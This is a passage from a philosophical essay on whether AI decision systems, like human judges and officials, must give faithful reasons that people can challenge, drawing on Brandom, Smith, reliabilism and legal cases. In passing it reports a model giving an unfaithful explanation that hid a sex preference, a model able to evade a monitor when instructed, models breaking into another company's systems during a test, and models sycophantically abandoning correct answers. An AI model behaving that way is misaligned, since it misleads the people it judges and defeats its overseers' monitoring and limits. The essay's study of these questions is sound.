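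Like this trick, Young's hint about an earlier conversation misinforms the model about its own previous answer. Hall's experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a view other than the one they expressed a few minutes earlier. Their original answers may still have had reasons behind them, though some participants may not have felt strongly either way.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

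John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) drew on such findings in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argued that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose thinking is also opaque, and that this double standard is hard to justify. In their view, we accept an official's stated reasons without scanning her brain, so the same kind of explanation should usually be enough for a machine's decision.

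Zerilli extends this argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He holds that a machine that takes over a human role should meet the same standards as a person in that role, unless something outweighs this presumption. An explanation can then be good enough to assess a decision if it describes the system in terms like beliefs and goals, so that the person affected can understand it, and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. It does not have to match the system's internal states. For example, when a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that it hoped to protect the local parks, and brain scans of the councillors would not help them.

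Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms. One reason for a higher standard is that people have a lot in common. If a judge says she was lenient because the defendant was sorry, we can guess fairly well what she would do with the next remorseful defendant. But a language model may change its verdict because someone has renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", and few people would think to ask about that.

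Much of the disagreement goes away when we apply Zerilli's conditions to the tests above. GPT-3.5's explanation of its choice of nurse was easy to understand, but it wrongly implied that the model would still prefer the 26-year-old after the sexes were swapped. The explanation therefore fails even if we hold machines to no higher standard than people.

Zerilli also thought that machine-learning systems were too simple to have deceptive motives, so people could assume their good faith. This was reasonable for the program he discussed, which estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending. The assumption is no longer safe for language models, since OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can evade a monitor when told to.

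Nobody can give a complete account of the process behind their own judgements, so it would be unfair to require one from a model before trusting it with anything. One unfaithful explanation also doesn't prove that a model never responds to reasons. Similarly, shoppers in one study cited quality to explain their choice between identical stockings, but this doesn't show that shoppers never choose anything for its quality.

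People also misreport their reasons, but that does not justify relying on a misleading explanation. Economists who suspected that employers' stated reasons were incomplete tested how employers behaved. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 invented CVs, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among black Americans. The first group received 50 per cent more calls for interview. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions evidence that hungry judges are harsher, which is likewise a reason to check judges more carefully.

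Such checks are also much easier to run on a model than on a person. The hospital cannot ask its ward manager to judge the same incident 100 times with a different nurse each time, because he would remember the earlier versions. It can do this with a program in an afternoon, so it has less excuse for accepting the program's explanations without checking them. If 50 hospitals used the same program, a preference missing from its explanations would affect the nurses in all 50.

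## Giving reasons and answering for them

A hospital that runs its program 100 times with a different nurse each time can find out what affects the verdict. But a nurse who thinks the verdict against her is wrong usually also wants somebody who will defend it to her, and who will withdraw it if she shows that it rests on a mistake. Some philosophers think that giving reasons is fundamentally a practice among people who can demand this of each other. If they are right, a complete account of what caused a judgement would still leave out part of what made it a judgement.

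### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we say someone knows something, we place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to. On his view, we are not describing what is going on inside her. A thermometer responds to heat more reliably than a person, but it can't justify its reading. Sellars thought that someone who reports that a tie is green knows this only if she is reliable about colours and knows that she is, so that she could offer her report as evidence.

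Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be right every time, but it doesn't understand what follows from the remark (that the thing is coloured), what conflicts with it (that the thing is green) or what would support it. For Brandom, a noise becomes a claim only through connections like these.

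To assert something, on his account, is to undertake a commitment. Other people then judge whether the speaker is entitled to it, and Brandom calls this scorekeeping. It has a few basic rules:

- A commitment brings its consequences with it, whether or not the speaker notices them.
- Some claims support others, so that being entitled to the first helps to entitle a speaker to the second.
- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.
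- Hearers normally grant entitlement until someone has grounds for a challenge. Otherwise nobody could ever finish justifying anything.

There is no official scorer. Each person keeps score for everyone, including herself, and the scores differ because people disagree about the facts.

### Keeping score on a broken promise

Suppose the nurse and her ward manager discuss the promise she broke. The table follows the manager's score.

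| Move | The nurse is committed to | The manager thinks she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| She says she was right to go | having been right | that claim, by default |
| He objects that a frightened man was relying on her; she answers that another patient was bleeding and nobody else could come | having been right; the bleeding; nobody else being free | all three |
| He shows her the ward log, which has a doctor at the bleeding patient's bedside before she left | the same three claims | the bleeding only |
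| She accepts the log and withdraws two claims, but adds that a drawn curtain hid the doctor from her | the bleeding; the doctor's presence; not having been able to know of it | all three |

The manager's first objection is a claim, and she could have asked him to support it. Her answer supports her verdict, but it also gives him two more claims to examine. He then attacks one of these, that nobody else was free, instead of the verdict. The log is incompatible with that claim, and without it the bleeding alone doesn't show that she was right to go.

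Her own score does not change until she accepts the log. She could have challenged it, for instance by saying that doctors on this ward sign in before they walk over. Once she accepts it, she has to give up the claim that she was right, but she can still claim that she was not to blame.

The retraction also affects other people. Suppose a colleague had relied on the nurse's word and told the frightened patient that the nurse had no choice. Brandom allows speakers to borrow entitlement from others, so if the colleague is asked for reasons, she can refer the question back to the nurse. After the retraction, the nurse has no entitlement for the colleague to borrow, so she has to correct what she told the patient.

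In this exchange, the reason "nobody else could come" opens the verdict to a particular objection. The hospital's program outputs "permissible" and stops, so it completes only the first step of the exchange.

### Whether a language model takes part

A language model can produce every move in the table. If someone asks it to defend the nurse and then describes the log, it can withdraw the right claims and keep the others. Brandom's rules do not restrict what the players are made of. So if the pattern of inferences and corrections is what counts, a model that reproduced it well enough would be a player.

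Several philosophers have defended parts of this view. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod argued that a model's sentences can be meaningful because they draw on a language people already share, even if the model has no thoughts of its own. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had gone further in 2004, arguing that an artificial agent could be accountable for what it does without having a mind or being responsible in the full human sense. People could respond to its misconduct by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

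The pattern view is attractive partly because researchers can test it. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten language models answer classification questions, then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell. A good scorekeeper gives up a claim because of evidence such as the doctor's log, not because somebody sounds doubtful. Newer models may be better at keeping their answers when challenged, but on this view, how a model responds to such challenges is the right thing to measure.

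Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no such test could settle the matter. He accepts that people and models really communicate, unlike critics who call the exchange an illusion because a model cannot keep track of what it is talking about. But he thinks that the human side does all the scorekeeping, for three reasons:

1. Only people enforce standards of correctness.
2. Only people bear commitments and answer for them.
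3. A model's output has no standing until people take it up.

According to Fenoglio, these conditions apply however capable the model is. To undertake a commitment, someone must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction them, and where they suffer the consequences of losing entitlement. He deliberately bases this requirement on position, which behaviour cannot prove.

Fenoglio gives the same reply to two kinds of experiment that might seem to count against his view. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted representations of known concepts in a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes, though unreliably, report them. Fenoglio says this shows a causal link between internal states and reports, but that such a link does not yet amount to a commitment. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let groups of models interact, and shared conventions emerged. Fenoglio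 calls these conventions stable patterns and says they become norms only if people treat them as norms.

The third condition does not separate models from people, because an unopened letter from the nurse has no effect on anyone's score either. The first condition is doubtful, because models often point out mistakes in what users tell them. Fenoglio would answer that the user decides whether to accept the correction, but when two people argue, each also decides whether to accept the other's corrections.

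He also claims that training on human preferences cannot give a model the reasons behind them, because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, where he follows Wittgenstein in holding that meaning and correctness depend on shared practices, not on anything inside a speaker. If reasons do not reside inside people either, then finding none inside a model does not show that it lacks them.

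The second condition is much stronger. After her retraction, the nurse's colleagues may check her next report more carefully, and she owes the frightened patient a more awkward apology. If she tells the same story tomorrow, they can hold today's retraction against her. In a new conversation with the next user, a model may still generate the claim that nobody else could come. It is unclear what would have broken its word, since the candidates include the conversation, the trained parameters and the company that runs them.

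A Canadian tribunal faced a practical version of this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Fenoglio similarly argues that people had to answer for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The supervisors may not have kept up with the models, but people had set the goal, the permissions and the boundaries.

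Present arrangements support Fenoglio's view, but they can change. A model with a lasting memory and a public record could at least be caught contradicting itself. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a normative position, and rules out only that a system could acquire one by becoming more capable. But capability matters more than he allows. Adults hold children answerable for more as the children get better at giving and accepting reasons. A child's abilities do not by themselves make her answerable, but they are a good reason to treat her as answerable, and it is hard to see why the same could never be true of a machine.

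### Caring whether it is so

Scorekeeping has the same weakness as the hospital's labels, because everyone on the ward could agree and still be wrong. Brandom replies that each scorekeeper distinguishes between what people think follows and what does follow, so nobody has to treat agreement as final. But something has to make a person look beyond the agreement, and John Haugeland thought social pressure could not explain why anyone would.

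Haugeland, an American philosopher, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He explained this in *Having Thought* (1998). To take a measurement as being about a real object, a person has to regard some combinations of results as impossible. If one of these turns up, she must look for a mistake rather than just record the result, then question her methods, and perhaps finally give up the whole way of thinking that made the result seem impossible. She will do this only if she is committed to getting the object right.

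The nurse does this when a monitor shows no pulse in a patient who is talking to her. She checks the sensor, and she would do so even if no one were there to judge her.

Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's work in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at. Judgement is deliberative thought that is dispassionate, suits the situation, and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded. Being dispassionate in this sense goes with caring about the world. A system with judgement must be able to tell appearance from reality, and the difference must matter to it.

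A program can easily flag a missing pulse in a talking patient as an error. Smith would not consider that enough, since the program would flag it only because the difference matters to us.

Smith wrote that neither deep learning nor any proposal for its successor would lead to genuine intelligence. Schrier, in his review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, stresses that larger versions of the same systems would not overcome the barrier Smith had in mind, because it was not a shortage of computing power. But Smith limited his claim to AI "as currently conceived". He expected people to have to live with intelligent creatures of their own making, so he can hardly have thought that no machine could ever have judgement. For Smith, then, a machine built in the right way could judge, whereas for Fenoglio no way of building it would be enough without a change in human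 institutions.

Mitchell thinks Smith's 2019 verdict still holds. She counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and conversing fluently as reckoning. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. Neither she nor Smith offers a test for this.

"Caring" can mean at least two things here. It might be a disposition to check, to keep checking when that is difficult, and to give up a comfortable conclusion. In that case, researchers could test for it and engineers could try to build it, perhaps with partial success. Or caring might require that things can go well or badly for the system itself. Then no record of the system's verdicts would show whether it cared, and it would be less clear what a person loses when a system that doesn't care judges her accurately.

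*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) makes a different criticism, that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. It may be a fitting standard for intelligence, but it gives little guidance about when to use AI. A human reviewer who has to finish 40 incident reports in a morning doesn't meet the standard either. Smith feared that we would rely on reckoning where a situation demands judgement, but a hospital can't tell from his distinction which situations those are. The essay adds that organisations were replacing judgement with calculation long before AI. It suggests that where to draw the boundary is partly a political question, which an account of intelligence cannot settle by itself.

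### The case for reliability

A hospital might reply that it needs correct verdicts, and that commitment and caring are not worth having if the verdicts are worse. Reliabilism, a respectable theory of knowledge, supports this reply. Under this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates reliabilism with a standard example. An expert bird-watcher and a novice both take a bird for a pink-spotted flycatcher, and both are right. The novice guessed, while the expert recognised the bird. Reliabilists say that only the expert was justified, although she could not describe how her brain identified it. A network trained on millions of pictures of birds is in the expert's position, and may be more accurate than she is. Doctors have long accepted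 something similar. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

However, reliability depends on the surroundings. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so they sometimes land on oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues therefore want users to keep checking that a system still suits the people it judges. They also think reliability justifies only belief in an output. In high-stakes cases, acting on the output also needs a moral justification, which has to come from human procedures around the machine.

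This suggests that people can trust a system's verdicts if it is reliable on cases of the relevant kind and those who chose to use it have an acceptable justification for that choice. The legal scholar Aziz Huq defended a similar idea in 2020, arguing that machine decisions do have justifying grounds, but designers supply them long before the decisions affect anyone.

The proposal can be very attractive. Suppose a program judges 98 per cent of incidents correctly and a human reviewer 90 per cent. In 1,000 incidents, the program makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer 100. Someone who prefers the reviewer because she gives reasons has to justify that choice to the 80 additional people who receive wrong verdicts.

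Reasons can change the comparison if they help people find mistakes. If appeals corrected more than 80 of the reviewer's 100 errors without introducing new ones, her verdicts would be more accurate than the program's. If they corrected only half, the program would still be much more accurate. The hospital could also let nurses appeal against the program by asking a person to decide the case afresh, though a nurse who doesn't know why she lost has little idea what evidence to bring.

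### What reasons do for the person judged

Reasons may be worth having even where they don't improve accuracy. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) make this case about government agencies in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They are concerned with algorithms whose predictions nobody can explain or independently check, such as a tool the UK Home Office used to give visa applicants risk ratings, and one that helped the Department for Work and Pensions choose which benefit claims to investigate.

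Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who turns down a claim for benefits. When the claimant asks why, the official explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but she has not explained the refusal. They think she has failed to treat the claimant as a rational person who can understand and assess what the state does to her. An agency that describes only how it designed and tested its algorithm fails claimants in the same way, which is their main objection to proposals like Huq's.

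Reasons also give people grounds for appeal. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court examined a decision to ask about citizenship in the census. The government said it needed the data to protect voting rights. The Court compared this reason with the record of how officials had reached the decision, and rejected it as contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications", which courts and the public can scrutinise. The challengers could show that the reason was false only because the government had stated it.

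A defender of algorithms can object that officials' brains are black boxes too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that courts ask which considerations the official thought favoured the decision, not what happened in her brain, and that people can usually say what those considerations were. This reply is less convincing given the evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi treat such misreports as occasional mistakes that courts can look for.

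Another objection is that an agency that knows its algorithm is accurate has a good reason to follow it, even if it can't explain a particular result. Agencies do sometimes act on such indirect reasons, for instance when they have no further evidence and must decide quickly. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that in those cases there is nothing more to tell the person affected. With an algorithm, particular facts about her did decide the result, and the agency acts on them without being able to tell her what they were.

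They describe all this as a drawback, but accept that accuracy and speed may often outweigh it. They also worry that the drawback grows as such systems accumulate. The sociologist Max Weber thought that modern people regard the world as explicable in principle, even if they never look for the explanation. Someone who is refused a visa, investigated over a benefit and denied bail by systems that nobody can explain would stop believing this about her own government.

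Respect for a person's agency matters a great deal, but a clear letter doesn't make up for an unjust refusal. A claimant who had to choose might well prefer a correct decision without reasons. Language models have also changed the problem since 2023, because an organization can now attach a fluent, personal explanation to any output. If the explanation doesn't match what produced the decision, the claimant will prepare her appeal against the wrong reasons.

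### A judge who doesn't know what to do

Reasons guide people in later cases as well. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) lists guidance among the things people want from an explanation of a decision about them, along with a chance to challenge the decision and compare their case with others. For example, a nurse who learns that she did nothing wrong because nobody else could come knows to look for a colleague first next time. She couldn't have learned this from the verdict alone.

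Cox argues that for all these purposes people want an "aligned" explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision also produced it. Opponents of AI judges often say that machines cannot provide one. Cox replies that good human judges often don't either. Her argument starts from judges who are unsure what they ought to do, and doesn't depend on bias, dishonesty or hidden brain processes.

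In her example, a self-driving car is heading out of control towards a junction where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into the car but can only make it swerve right. It hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. On one theory of the law, Turner must compensate him because she used him as a mere means of saving others. On the conventional theory, saving the public is a complete defence. The judge finds the two theories equally convincing, and each implies that deciding the other way would be a serious wrong.

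A judge who is undecided between two theories must write an opinion whichever way he rules. Each theory supports one result and one set of reasons for it, and neither supports admitting in the opinion that he could as easily have ruled the other way. Cox argues that disclosing this uncertainty would almost certainly defeat the judge's own aim of doing what a judge ought to do. So the judge gives the reasons that belong to one theory and leaves out how he chose it.

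The gap can be wider when the risks are unequal. Suppose the judge is 60 per cent confident in the theory that favours Primo, but thinks that wrongly denying Turner a complete defence would do three times as much harm as wrongly denying Primo compensation. Ruling for Primo then carries an expected harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and ruling for Turner one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If he minimises expected harm, he will rule for Turner and write an opinion defending the theory he thinks is probably wrong. (Philosophers dispute whether one can compare harms across rival theories like this.)

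This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers human judges because their explanations are aligned. But the judge still differs from an unexplained algorithm, because he knows how he reached his decision and could say so. Everything he weighed was also legally legitimate, whereas people who demand aligned explanations mostly fear a hidden reliance on something like race or looks. Despite his uncertainty, he could still meet a weaker demand, that nothing improper decided the case.

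Cox uses the same uncertainty to argue against those who say that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They assume that we know which decision is better. The hospital's figure of 98 per cent depends on a list of correct verdicts, and the hospital may not know whether a promise to a patient with dementia binds a nurse as tightly as any other promise. If its engineers pick an answer and build it in, the program will apply that answer to every such patient, however doubtful it is and however much harm it would do if wrong. Some computer scientists are therefore working on systems that remain uncertain about their own objectives.

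Cox thinks the important choice is whether to resolve such doubts once, for thousands of cases, or one case at a time. Driverless cars probably need general rules, because a crash leaves no time to deliberate. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases individually. She does not claim to know the answer in general, and warns that the two approaches can lead to conflicting results.

Scorekeeping helps explain why the uncertain judge's opinion is still worth having. By publishing it, he commits himself to its reasons, whatever doubts he had. Primo's lawyers can attack those reasons on appeal, and the next defendant can rely on them. These benefits require someone to stand behind the opinion, whether or not it records what he thought.

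A ward manager could take responsibility for a program's reasons in the same way by signing the letter it drafts. The nurse could then show him the log, and he would have to answer her or withdraw the verdict. He can answer her only if he has read her file and understands why the reason in the letter is supposed to count. If he signs 200 letters a day, she can still hold him responsible, but he won't be able to answer her.
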